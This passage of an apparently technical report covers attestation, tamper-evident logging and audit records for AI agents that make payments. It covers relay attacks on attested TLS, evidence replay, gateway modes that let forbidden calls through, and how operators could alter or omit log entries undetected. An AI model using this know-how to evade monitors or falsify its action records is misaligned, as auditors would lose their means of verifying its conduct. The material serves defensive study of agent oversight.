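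Veraison did not compare the nonce in the quote with the session's nonce. Sokolov did not submit a replayed quote in this run, but he concludes that one could have received an affirming result, because its signature and register values would have been correct. The gap is easy to miss because the session did include a nonce. Veraison's TPM component is a volunteer-maintained reference implementation, and Sokolov stresses that he was not testing a service in commercial use.

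To close the gap, the component should extract the nonce from the quote. The verifier's policy should then compare it with the expected nonce and return "contraindicated" if they differ. If a verifier can't do this, the payment service has to compare the nonces itself and refuse the payment if they don't match.

The good quote received an "affirming" status even though it came from an emulated TPM rather than a chip. Sokolov had configured Veraison to trust the emulated TPM's public key directly, so there was no manufacturer's certificate to check. The hardware value was correctly 0, but a relying party that saw only "affirming" could easily have assumed that real hardware had produced the quote.

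Veraison also did not check whether the action was authorised, and it did not appraise the action record together with the quote. Sokolov had to give it the exact register value expected for one record, which would not work in practice because each new record produces a new value. A verifier can instead store the approved register value from before the record and extend it with the record's hash to calculate the expected value.

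The two runs show that a checker can distinguish these cases if the TPM signs only accurate quotes. They don't prove anything about real hardware, because the TPM was emulated, and an emulated TPM is an ordinary program that its owner can change.

Sokolov also lists six test cases that implementers should publish: good evidence, a changed measurement, a forged quote, a stale replay, a changed action or outcome, and a permission that belongs to a different action. The payment service could send all six to a verifier before relying on it. In the last case, the correct outcome is an affirming result for the machine and a refusal of the payment, so a test that records only "valid" or "invalid" can't capture both.

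### Evidence from one machine, a connection to another

The checks so far establish that a genuine machine is running an approved build, but not necessarily that the relying party is talking to that machine. Suppose the furniture maker wants to send the purchasing agent a confidential list of the highest prices it will pay. The furniture maker's computer connects using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

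A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on a shared secret. TLS derives one set of keys from this secret for the rest of the handshake and another for the application data, such as the price list. The server normally proves its identity by sending a certificate and signing the handshake with the matching private key. In attested TLS, the server also provides attestation evidence, which it can produce before, during or after the handshake.

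*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS, which produces evidence before the handshake, and a proposed IETF protocol that produces it during the handshake. In both, the evidence replaces the usual certificate. The client learns that some genuine machine is running the approved build, but not that it has reached the server it asked for. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the connection to another machine running the same build.

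Diversion can be a threat even if the other machine runs the same software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that this is so only when someone can physically attack that machine. The furniture maker might expect a machine in a guarded data centre but reach one in the attacker's workshop, where the attacker can tamper with its memory. Mihalcea recommends keeping the ordinary certificate alongside the evidence, and including in the evidence an identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes a proof of which organisation owns the machine.

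A relay attack can work even when the client checks the certificate. It goes as follows:

1. The furniture maker's computer tries to connect to the agent but reaches the attacker, who receives its nonce.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the agent's machine and passes on the nonce.
3. The machine returns genuine, fresh evidence that covers the nonce and the public half of its TLS key.
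4. The attacker forwards the evidence to the furniture maker and signs that handshake with a stolen copy of the private half.
5. The furniture maker's computer accepts the evidence and encrypts the price list with keys that it shares with the attacker.

### The seven bindings

A designer can try to prevent relaying by including data from the connection in the evidence. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) modelled seven such bindings, all of which a server would use during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. One value used in these bindings is the early exporter, which both sides derive from the connection's secrets early in the handshake.

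| What the evidence covers | Where developers use it | What the evidence is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | Nothing in the client's connection |
| A separate attestation nonce | No known product | Nothing in the client's connection |
| The early exporter | No known product | The shared secret only |
| The server's public key | No known product | Nothing in the client's connection |
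| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | The shared secret only |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Nothing in the client's connection |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier version of the proposed IETF protocol | The shared secret only |

To protect the price list, the evidence would have to be tied to the keys that encrypt application data, and none of the seven achieves this. The researchers' improved binding ties it only to the handshake keys. They suspect that no method confined to the handshake can do better without extra assumptions. TLS calculates the application keys partly from the handshake messages, which include the evidence, so the evidence cannot contain a value derived from those keys.

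Producing the evidence after the handshake avoids this problem. Both sides can then derive a value from the finished connection, and the machine includes it in its report. An attacker in the middle has two connections with two different values, so evidence from one fails on the other. Sardar and colleagues believe this approach can tie evidence to the application keys. The client must not send its data until the check passes.

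*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which gives existing programs a check for the current connection without changing the programs or their TLS libraries. It keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity. The researchers tested it on protected virtual machines from Hygon, a Chinese processor maker.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

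The best-known result of this research is CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the flaw affects Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads on protected machines, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. No other product is listed. The description includes version 0.8.2, but the accompanying list of affected versions ends just before it, so it is safer for users of that version to assume they are affected.

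The attacker must first extract the machine's temporary TLS key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* attributes this to physical access or to advanced attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour. Sardar and colleagues emphasise that the method fails even without physical access. The two accounts are compatible because software can carry out some of these advanced attacks. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists local access to the machine and high attack complexity among the score's components.

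SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* links the CVE to Meta and to Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that protects groups of programs in the cloud. Sardar and colleagues also list Meta's system as vulnerable. Contrast has since received its own entry, CVE-2026-100835, which covers versions before 1.16.0, according to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026).

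| Product or specification | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Its developers announced the problem in February and published an advisory in March, with a score of 7.8 |
| Privasys's versions of two TLS libraries | Privasys acknowledged on 9 and 10 July that the CVE applied |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | The maintainers declared it vulnerable on 17 July and archived it five days later |
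| Proposed IETF protocol | Its authors withdrew the draft on 23 July |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July, with a score of 7.4 |
| Meta's Private Processing | The researchers' timeline, which runs to the end of July, contains no acknowledgement from Meta |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* discusses the limits of the developers' own design and credits the researchers. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* also accepts the finding but objects to headlines claiming that the whole technology is broken. Anjuna argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation itself intact. Anjuna has an interest in making this argument because it sells confidential-computing software, but it is a fair reading of this particular result.

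Sardar and colleagues prove that attestation during the handshake fails to deliver one protection. Their proofs don't establish their stronger claim, that it does AI agents more harm than good, because a client that uses ordinary TLS has no evidence about the server's software at all. The stronger claim is more plausible where the evidence replaces the certificate, because the client then gives up a check it used to have. In August, the researchers had ten more reports under disclosure, with their own preliminary scores as high as 9.8, so the problems may turn out to be worse than those known so far.

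The purchasing agent's payments are less exposed than the price list. The runtime connects to the payment service as a client, and the ProVerif models cover only servers that attest. More importantly, the identity key signs the payment order itself, so a relay attacker could read the order but could not change the amount without that key. API keys are more exposed, unless the key service encrypts them to a key in the hardware report.

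### How often to repeat the check

An agent may keep a connection open for days. Mihalcea notes that evidence from the start of a connection describes the machine only at that moment, and that an agent's prompt, tools and choice of model can change more often than the software underneath. The payment service should therefore be able to ask for new evidence at intervals or on demand, without a new handshake.

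Repeating an attestation is useful only if the evidence can change. SEV-SNP's launch measurement stays the same after launch, so measured software inside the virtual machine has to record each new configuration, for example by extending a TPM register.

How often the payment service has to check depends on how the machine records changes. Suppose the evidence shows only the current setting, the payment service checks every 10 minutes, and the software company switches off the spending rule for two minutes at a random time. There is a 20% chance that a check falls within those two minutes. If the company knows the schedule, it can switch the rule off between checks.

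With a TPM register, the next check will detect the change however briefly it lasted, because software can't undo an extension. The interval between checks then affects only how long detection takes, which is at most 10 minutes and five on average. The company could clear the register by restarting the machine, but a TPM quote also includes a restart count, so the verifier can require a full new check when the count goes up.

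Ten minutes is still long enough for a modified runtime to spend the whole 5,000 euros. The purchasing agent pays only a few invoices an hour, so the payment service can demand fresh evidence before each one. In Omega, attesting each request took about a fifth of a second. A payment service that handles thousands of agents might accept a result up to five minutes old for small payments and require new evidence for those above 1,000 euros. It should also repeat the check immediately after a restart, a move to another machine, a policy change or the discovery of a serious firmware flaw.

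Even a check immediately before the payment leaves a gap, because the configuration can change after the machine has produced its evidence. Mihalcea doubts that frequent checks can remove this risk completely. The approved build can narrow the gap by refusing configuration changes from when it requests the report until it has signed the payment order. Whoever reviews the build has to confirm that it really refuses them, because the report will contain the same hash whether or not it does.

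## Recording an agent's actions and tying each record to the runtime

Fresh evidence before each payment shows the payment service what software is running at that moment. An auditor who investigates the payment six months later needs a record of what the agent did and a way to connect that record to the software the verifier checked.

### Four places to put the recorder

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | Who could falsify its record |
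|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through a logging tool that the model calls | The reason the model gives for paying | Changes the runtime made before or after the model's reply, and anything the model does not report | The model, a hidden instruction in an invoice, the runtime, the operator |
| The runtime | The model's full input, its reply, the tool calls and their results | What a program started by a tool does on its own, and what happens to a request after it leaves | A modified runtime, the operator and the host, unless a TEE protects and measures the recorder |
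| A proxy or signing service that the call must pass | Each request, and the response if that passes through too | The prompt, the invoice and any action that takes another route | Whoever runs the proxy or signing service |
| The payment service | The order that arrived and the money that moved | The model's reasons and the agent's dealings with anyone else | The payment service |

A note from the model may help explain why it paid, but the model can get the facts wrong. It might write that it paid 480 euros after producing a tool call for 4,800. The runtime has the tool call itself and the invoice text that the model received, but it can lose track of programs that its tools start. In a blog post about the experimental recorder AgentTrace, Khare notes that a process monitor similarly cannot stop an action outside the process it owns.

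A proxy records each call as it passes through, so it doesn't need the runtime's account of the call. But if the runtime can also connect to the payment service directly, it can pay without leaving an entry in the proxy's log. A signing service that holds the only copy of the identity key prevents unlogged payments, because the payment service rejects unsigned orders. The signing service's log may still include orders that it signed but the runtime never sent.

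The payment service has the best record of whether money moved, and the software company cannot alter that record. But the payment service may be a party to the dispute, for example if the furniture maker complains that the service processed an order twice.

Even four matching records can be misleading. If a modified runtime shows the model an invoice for 4,800 euros instead of 480, the model, the runtime, the proxy and the payment service will all record a payment of 4,800. The auditor has to compare these records with the supplier's own copy of the invoice to find the fraud.

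### The action evidence package

The draft by Sokolov describes a signed record called an action evidence package (AEP). The full record can contain a detailed event log. A shorter set of claims identifies one action and refers to everything else by digest, which is another word for a hash. For a payment of 480 euros, the claims could be:

| Claim | What it contains | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
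| `aep_action_id` | An identifier that the recorder uses only once | "timber-0007" |
| `aep_authority_ref` | Digest of the exact permission | The manager's signed mandate: one supplier, 5,000 euros in total, until 6 p.m. on Friday |
| `aep_action_digest` | Digest of the action request | The order to pay the supplier 480 euros |
| `aep_outcome_digest` | Digest of the result | The payment service's receipt |
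| `aep_previous_digest` (optional) | Digest of the record before this one | The record for "timber-0006" |
| `aep_platform_evidence_ref` | Digest of the hardware evidence or the attestation result | The SEV-SNP report for the cloud machine |
| `aep_audit_context` (optional) | A reference that helps an auditor find related records | "order-318" |

The authority digest prevents the software company from later claiming it relied on a broader mandate. The identifier lets the payment service detect reuse of the record, but only if the service keeps a list of the identifiers it has accepted. The previous digest links the records in a hash chain.

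Sokolov wants the action digest to cover the request at the point where it can take effect. In the payment example, it covers the final order, after every program that could change the order has finished. The signature on the claims must cover the authority, action, outcome and platform digests. A web address cannot replace a digest, because somebody could change the file at that address.

The format doesn't yet specify how to encode the claims or which signature algorithm to use, so two companies would have to agree on both before exchanging records. Sokolov's Tyche Institute registered a file type for AEPs in August 2026, but he notes that registration does not mean anyone reviewed the format.

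### Exact byte rules

A hash function works on bytes, and the same payment order can have many byte forms. These two JSON objects describe the same payment:

`{"amount":480,"currency":"EUR"}`

`{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 480.00}`

They have different SHA-256 digests. If the recorder hashes the first and the auditor's software rebuilds the order as the second, an unaltered record will look forged.

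A careless rule can also give two different orders the same digest. Suppose the recorder joins the amount directly to the invoice number. A payment of 48 euros for invoice 0123 and a payment of 480 euros for invoice 123 both become "480123", so the digest cannot show which one the agent made.

Sokolov therefore requires each format based on his claims to specify the exact bytes. A format can use RFC 8785, a standard for writing JSON in a single way. It sorts the fields, removes spaces and fixes the form of numbers, so both objects above become the first one. It does not convert 48,000 cents into 480 euros, so the two sides must also agree on units. The recorder can instead hash the order exactly as sent and keep a copy of those bytes.

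### Why a signed success is still a claim

The outcome digest shows which result the recorder wrote down. If the runtime made up the result "paid", the digest and signature will still be valid even though the supplier has not received the money. Sokolov states that such a result remains a claim without independent evidence of the effect.

A receipt signed by the payment service is better evidence, because the runtime cannot forge that signature. The receipt should include the action identifier and the digest of the order, so that the software company cannot attach it to another payment. It still proves only what the payment service confirmed, so a receipt for an accepted order does not show that the money reached the supplier.

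Sokolov also describes a weakness in records that only refer to the hardware evidence. Anyone with the recorder's signing key could write a second record of the same payment, change the outcome to "failed" and refer to the same genuine hardware report. To prevent this, the hardware-signed report must also cover the outcome. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* describes such a report, which is signed in a protected environment and includes the SHA-256 digest of the agent's response.

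The order of the steps matters because two files cannot each contain the other's complete hash. On SEV-SNP, the recorder could work as follows:

1. It receives the payment service's receipt and hashes it.
2. It requests a hardware report whose user data covers a nonce, the recorder's public key and the receipt's digest.
3. It puts the digest of that report into the AEP claims and signs them.

The public key links the report to the key that signs the records. Sokolov's own experiments with an emulated TPM tied the outcome to the hardware evidence but not to the recorder's key. The verifier must also know that the measurement covers the recorder. Otherwise, the report shows only that some program supplied those digests.

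### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) covers more of the agent's surroundings than an AEP does. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) describes version 0.1 as one signed token in the EAT format and gives a sample record for a payments agent.

| Part of the record | What it contains | What a relying party still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's SPIFFE identifier | Who issued the identifier |
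| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Who computed the hash |
| Runtime | The type of hardware and the measurement | Whether the measurement belongs to an approved build |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and the enforcement mode | Whether the rules are suitable |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Who chose the label |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and their number | What the calls contained |
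| Build provenance | How and where someone built the software | Whether the source code is sound |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict and policy | Whether to trust that verifier |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public log | Whether the entry matches the record |
| Confirmation key | The public key for checking the signature | Whether the private key is in the measured environment |

The sample includes a hash of the weights for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not release those weights, so an ordinary operator's runtime could not have computed the hash. In a real record, the provider would have to supply this value, and the TEE's signature would not confirm it.

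AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes the program that produces these records, a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs inside a TEE, where it checks each tool call against written rules, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain. When the session ends, the gateway signs the TRACE record with a key that never leaves the TEE. The signature covers the measurement, the hash of the rules, the public key and the state of the hash chain. In version 0.2, it also covers a list of each call's tool name, data class and decision.

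This list would show that the purchasing agent called the payment tool and that the gateway allowed it. It omits the amount, so an auditor needs a fuller record of the call to tell whether the agent paid 480 or 4,800 euros.

The gateway hashes its own code, rules and settings, and on SEV-SNP it puts the result in the report's user data. A modified gateway could put the approved hash there instead. The verifier therefore also needs a launch measurement that covers the gateway, because software inside the virtual machine cannot choose that measurement.

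### Settings that change what the record proves

The gateway can run in software mode on any computer. It still signs a record, but no hardware backs the signature. A relying party that checks only the signature could mistake this record for one from a TEE.

The rules can run in three modes. In the default "enforcing" mode, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In "advisory" mode it logs them but lets them through, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks them. A payment of 50,000 euros could therefore go through even though the record contains the correct hash of a policy that limits payments to 5,000 euros. The payment service must check the mode as well.

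An earlier description, *cMCP* (2026), has the gateway detect hardware automatically, looking for SEV-SNP first, then TDX, then a TPM. AgenTrust's later version looks for a TPM before SEV-SNP, except on Azure's confidential machines, and selects the first one it finds. A machine with both could therefore produce evidence that AgenTrust rates as "medium" assurance when "high" was available. The operator can avoid this by naming the hardware in the configuration.

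By default, the gateway treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours and produces one record per session. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) confirms that the gateway can optionally produce a record for every call. The payment service should ask for this setting, or it might have to wait until the session ends to get a record of a disputed payment.

### Who developed TRACE, and what it cannot show

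TRACE appeared at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE, a seller of confidential-computing products, had contributed the specification to it. The foundation credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute with developing TRACE together, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes OPAQUE as the developer and the others as supporters.

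The foundation promised governance that no single vendor controls. It also said the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. It is therefore unclear who will do that work.

The backers have a commercial interest in TRACE. AMD and Intel sell processors that produce the evidence, and Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer. He proposes that anyone be able to produce evidence for free while companies charge to vouch for it. He acknowledges that this could concentrate power again, which an open format is supposed to prevent. The foundation's figure of nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks does not show how many organisations use TRACE, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

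Siddique explains that TRACE's records cover only the gateway, meaning the tools the agent called, the decisions and the rules. They do not yet cover the software on the tool's server. The gateway also cannot record a call that bypasses it, and AgenTrust describes its sandbox for agents on Linux as experimental. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did," which overstates what the records can prove.

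TRACE's evidence also does not prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, as Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*. If the agent paid the approved supplier 480 euros for timber that never arrived, the record would still list an allowed call under the approved rules, and every signature would be valid.

### Conversation records

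An auditor who wants to know why the agent paid for missing timber needs the text that the model read and wrote. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common format for recording it in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*. A record contains a whole session, with separate entries for the user's messages, the model's replies, its reasoning where available, tool calls, tool results and system events. Each entry can include a timestamp and a link to the previous entry. The format also has fields for the files an agent changed and the version of the source code, which are useful for coding agents but of little use for a purchasing agent.

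The recorder signs the record in COSE, a compact standard format for signed data. The draft's first goal is to provide assurance that the recording matches the actual conversation. A signature alone cannot do this, so Birkholz and colleagues also want evidence about how the recorder worked. Their format can be part of RATS evidence.

*Agent Audit Trail*, a competing draft by Sharif from August 2026, defines a log of individual events with required fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, the outcome and a trust level. A hash chain links the records, but signatures are optional. Without signatures, whoever controls the log can change an entry and recompute every later hash.

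| Format | What one record covers | Main contents | Connection to hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action evidence package | One action | Digests of the permission, request and result | Required digest of the evidence or attestation result |
| TRACE | One session by default | Measurement, rules and tool calls | Part of the record, except in software mode |
| Conversation record | One session | Full messages, tool calls and results | Possible, but a signature alone does not provide it |

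Sokolov allows an AEP to refer to a conversation record by its digest, so the payment service can check the payment without seeing the conversation. The auditor can later ask the software company for the conversation and check its hash against the digest.

### Privacy costs

A full conversation record can contain employees' names, bank details, prices and confidential messages. Birkholz and colleagues warn that messages and tool results may contain personal data. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, which would meet several audit frameworks' requirements, but note that this conflicts with the principle of storing as little personal data as possible.

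Even a record that contains only digests can reveal information. Sokolov warns that stable identifiers let outsiders connect actions across services. If the agent uses the same identifier with its bank, its supplier and a delivery company, those organisations could combine their records to reconstruct the furniture maker's purchases. He recommends a separate identifier for each context unless someone needs to connect the records.

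Hashing also does not hide a value that someone can guess. Suppose a competitor knows the supplier and the format of the payment order, but not the amount. There are only 500,000 possible amounts in whole cents up to 5,000 euros. An ordinary computer can hash all of them in about a second and compare the results with the action digest.

The usual protection is a salt, which is a long random value that the recorder adds before hashing:

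digest = SHA-256(salt ‖ payment order)

The recorder gives the salt and the order only to people who may check the payment. A competitor without the salt can no longer test guesses. But if the software company loses the salt, or claims to have, the auditor cannot check the order either. The furniture maker could keep its own copy to avoid depending on the software company.

Redaction has a similar drawback. An Internet-Draft by Emirdag describes a "redaction receipt", which shows that someone removed a field before signing the record and preserves the SHA-256 hash of the original value. An auditor who finds a copy of the value can check it against the hash. Without a copy, the auditor can only test guesses, which works for a short account number but not for a long message. Salting the hash stops outsiders from guessing the account number but also stops the auditor from doing so.

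Deleting a conversation after a set period has the same effect on the digest in an AEP. The signature still verifies, and the digest still proves that the recorder had some particular file, but nobody can tell from the digest whether the invoice contained a hidden instruction.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

AgenTrust and Sharif present their formats as ways to meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, to be able to record events automatically. The logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose and help identify situations where it may present a risk.

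The Act sets more detailed minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. These logs must include when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Birkholz and colleagues cite the input rule as support for recording prompts in general, but it covers only these biometric systems.

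Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that only pays a timber supplier probably does not fall into either group.

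Neither article requires tamper evidence or mentions signatures, hash chains or hardware attestation, so an ordinary text log could satisfy their wording. Birkholz and colleagues write that all the frameworks they examined require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs, but they cite no provision of the AI Act in support. Elsewhere they connect signed records with Article 19, which concerns keeping the logs. AgenTrust also cites Article 15, which requires suitable cybersecurity for high-risk systems. A provider might protect its logs to meet that requirement, but the article does not specify how.

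Birkholz and colleagues report that PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires companies to keep audit logs for 12 months and to prevent anyone from altering them retroactively. If the purchasing agent paid by card, its logs could fall under this standard, which is stricter than the AI Act.

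## Detecting altered, deleted and missing log entries

Suppose the furniture maker's auditor asks the software company for the purchasing agent's log and receives four signed payment records. The log can still be wrong in several ways. Somebody may have changed an entry after the runtime wrote it, for example by lowering a payment from 900 euros to 600 (alteration), or cut off the latest entries (truncation). The company may show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the payment service (a split view, or equivocation). Or the runtime may never have recorded one of the payments (omission).

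### A hash chain with four entries

A real hash chain uses a function such as SHA-256. In this simplified one, each entry's hash is the remainder when three times the previous hash, plus the payment in euros, is divided by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Payment | Hash in the log | Hash if entry 2 says 600 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 euros | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 900 euros | 12 | 3 |
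| 3 | 650 euros | 7 | 77 |
| 4 | 720 euros | 62 | 78 |

If an intruder changes the payment in entry 2 and nothing else, the auditor computes a hash of 3 where the log has 12. If the intruder corrects that hash too, the auditor computes 77 for entry 3, where the log has 7. To hide the change, the intruder has to replace every hash from entry 2 onwards. Hiding a deletion from the middle or a swap of two entries also requires replacing every hash from that point onwards. Deleting entry 4 from the end is easier to hide, because entries 1 to 3 form a valid chain without it.

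Signatures stop an intruder who does not have the signing key. If the recorder signs each hash, the intruder can compute the hashes 3, 77 and 78 but cannot sign them. An operator who holds the key, such as the software company, could change entry 2, recompute the later hashes and sign the whole chain again. The auditor would find nothing wrong, because the new file contains no trace of the old hashes. Timestamps in the entries do not help, since the company writes those as well.

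### Forward-secure signing

Forward-secure signing protects old entries from somebody who takes over the machine later. The recorder uses each key for a limited period, derives the next key from it and then destroys it. If H is a hash function and the recorder changes keys every night:

Tuesday's key = H(Monday's key)

Wednesday's key = H(Tuesday's key)

An attacker who breaks in on Wednesday finds only Wednesday's key. The attacker can compute Thursday's and Friday's keys by hashing it, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get Tuesday's. AMD's firmware keys rely on the same one-way property, but an attacker who gets one can derive the older keys and not the newer ones.

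Bellare and Yee analysed this kind of protection for logs in 1997. A year later, Schneier and Kelsey described a logging system that changes the key after every entry. Both used symmetric keys, so the same secret creates and verifies each check value. An auditor who stored Monday's key at the start can recompute all the later keys and check the whole log. But the auditor could also forge the whole log with that key, so the log would be weak evidence in a dispute between the auditor and the software company. To avoid this, the recorder can create a new key pair for each period, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then destroy the old private key.

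The attacker can still rewrite all of Wednesday's entries, including those from before the break-in, because Wednesday's key signed them. Shorter periods leave fewer entries exposed. To make truncation harder, the recorder can end each period with a signed marker that gives the number of entries. If the attacker deletes Tuesday's last two entries, the number in the marker no longer matches the log, and the attacker cannot sign a new marker for Tuesday. If the attacker instead deletes everything after Monday, the auditor sees a log that ends on Monday and has to find out whether the agent stopped working then.

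This method does not stop an operator who was dishonest from the beginning, because the software company could keep a copy of Monday's key and re-sign the log at any time. The method protects the auditor from the company only if approved code creates the keys inside protected hardware and destroys them there. Ganesan intends something like this for the evidence key that signs the Agent Authenticator's log. He describes the key as forward-secure but does not specify a signing scheme.

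### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A hash chain is slow to check when an auditor wants to look at only one entry. To confirm that the first of a million entries leads to the latest hash, the auditor needs at least the content hash of every later entry, which comes to about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces this to less than a kilobyte by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, and so on until only one hash is left. That last hash is the root. For eight entries with hashes h1 to h8:

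h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), and likewise h5678

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the entry along with h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each doubling of the log adds one level.

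| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A million entries need 20 hashes because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is 1,048,576, and each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and has eight on Tuesday. The auditor kept Monday's root, and the software company now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor makes two calculations:

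H(h1234 ‖ h56) must equal Monday's root

H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)) must equal Tuesday's root

If the company had changed entry 2 overnight, h1234 would have changed too, and the company could not have found one value that fits both roots. If it had cut the log to five entries, the auditor would have seen that the log had shrunk. The auditor only has to store the old root and the number of entries.

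In 2009, Crosby and Wallach proposed a tree of this kind for logs kept by untrusted operators. For a log of 80 million events, a proof from their tree was 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes from a hash chain. Their design relies on auditors to keep requesting proofs, since an operator can freely change a log that nobody checks. Certificate Transparency, the best-known use of Merkle trees for logging, records the certificates that identify websites. A website's owner can search its logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name.

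### Split views and outside witnesses

A consistency proof covers only the roots that one reader has seen. The software company could keep two logs from the start. The furniture maker would see a log without the fifth payment, while the payment service, which knows about that payment, would see a log that includes it. Both logs would change only by adding entries, so every proof would pass. The two readers would discover the difference if they compared their roots for the same number of entries, but they may never be in touch.

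A witness makes that comparison for them. An individual draft on the IETF's document server defines a witness for agent logs as a party independent of the log's operator. The witness checks that each new signed root is consistent with the earlier ones, adds its own signature and publishes the signature where the operator cannot remove it. If an honest witness has signed a root for a log with five entries, it will refuse to sign a different five-entry root for the same log.

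Readers also have to agree on how many witnesses must sign. Suppose there are three witnesses, and readers accept a root with any one signature. The company could show its two logs to two different witnesses, and neither would notice the conflict. If readers require two signatures out of three, the two logs must have at least one witness in common, so the company needs a dishonest witness who will sign both. In general, if readers require k signatures from n witnesses, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both logs. With four signatures out of five, the company would have to corrupt at least three witnesses.

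Witnesses also catch alteration and truncation, but only in entries they have already covered. If a witness checks the log every hour, the company has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

### What halo-record's witness can prove

Brian Kuan's *halo-record* is an open-source package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. Its witness stores only the number of entries and the latest hash, so it never receives their contents. In the example above, it would store 4 and 62. If the software company later showed a chain of four entries ending in the hash 78, or of three entries ending in the hash 7, the auditor could see that somebody had changed it.

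The project's page warns that an operator who holds the chain can delete a day's unfavorable records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all, and the chain will still look consistent. But the page also claims that a self-held chain proves nobody edited or reordered anything, and describes the log as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". Neither claim is true of a chain without an outside witness. The hashes use no secret, so an operator who can rebuild the chain after deleting a record can also rebuild it after editing one. In the demonstration, users can delete a line and see the deletion flagged in the report, but a dishonest operator would also recompute the hashes.

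A witness only partly solves the completeness problem, although the page presents it as the solution. If the witness has stored a count of four, it can expose a log that later has three entries, but it cannot detect a fifth payment that the agent made and nobody recorded.

By default, the witness can be a file on the operator's own machine, which the operator can rewrite along with the log. According to the page, the customer must have reason to trust the witness. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by running such a witness as a service, and that most of the project's early users are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

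### The SCITT transparency service

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is the IETF's general design for logs that an outside organisation keeps. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. It was published in June 2026 as RFC 9943 and is a Proposed Standard, the first of the two levels on the IETF's standards track. The document deals with software supply chains, where a developer might sign statements about a new release, but the design does not depend on what the statements contain.

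The organisation that keeps the log is called a transparency service. For the purchasing agent, registration would work as follows:

1. The software company signs a record of the payment and sends it to the transparency service. If the record is confidential, it can sign and send a hash instead.
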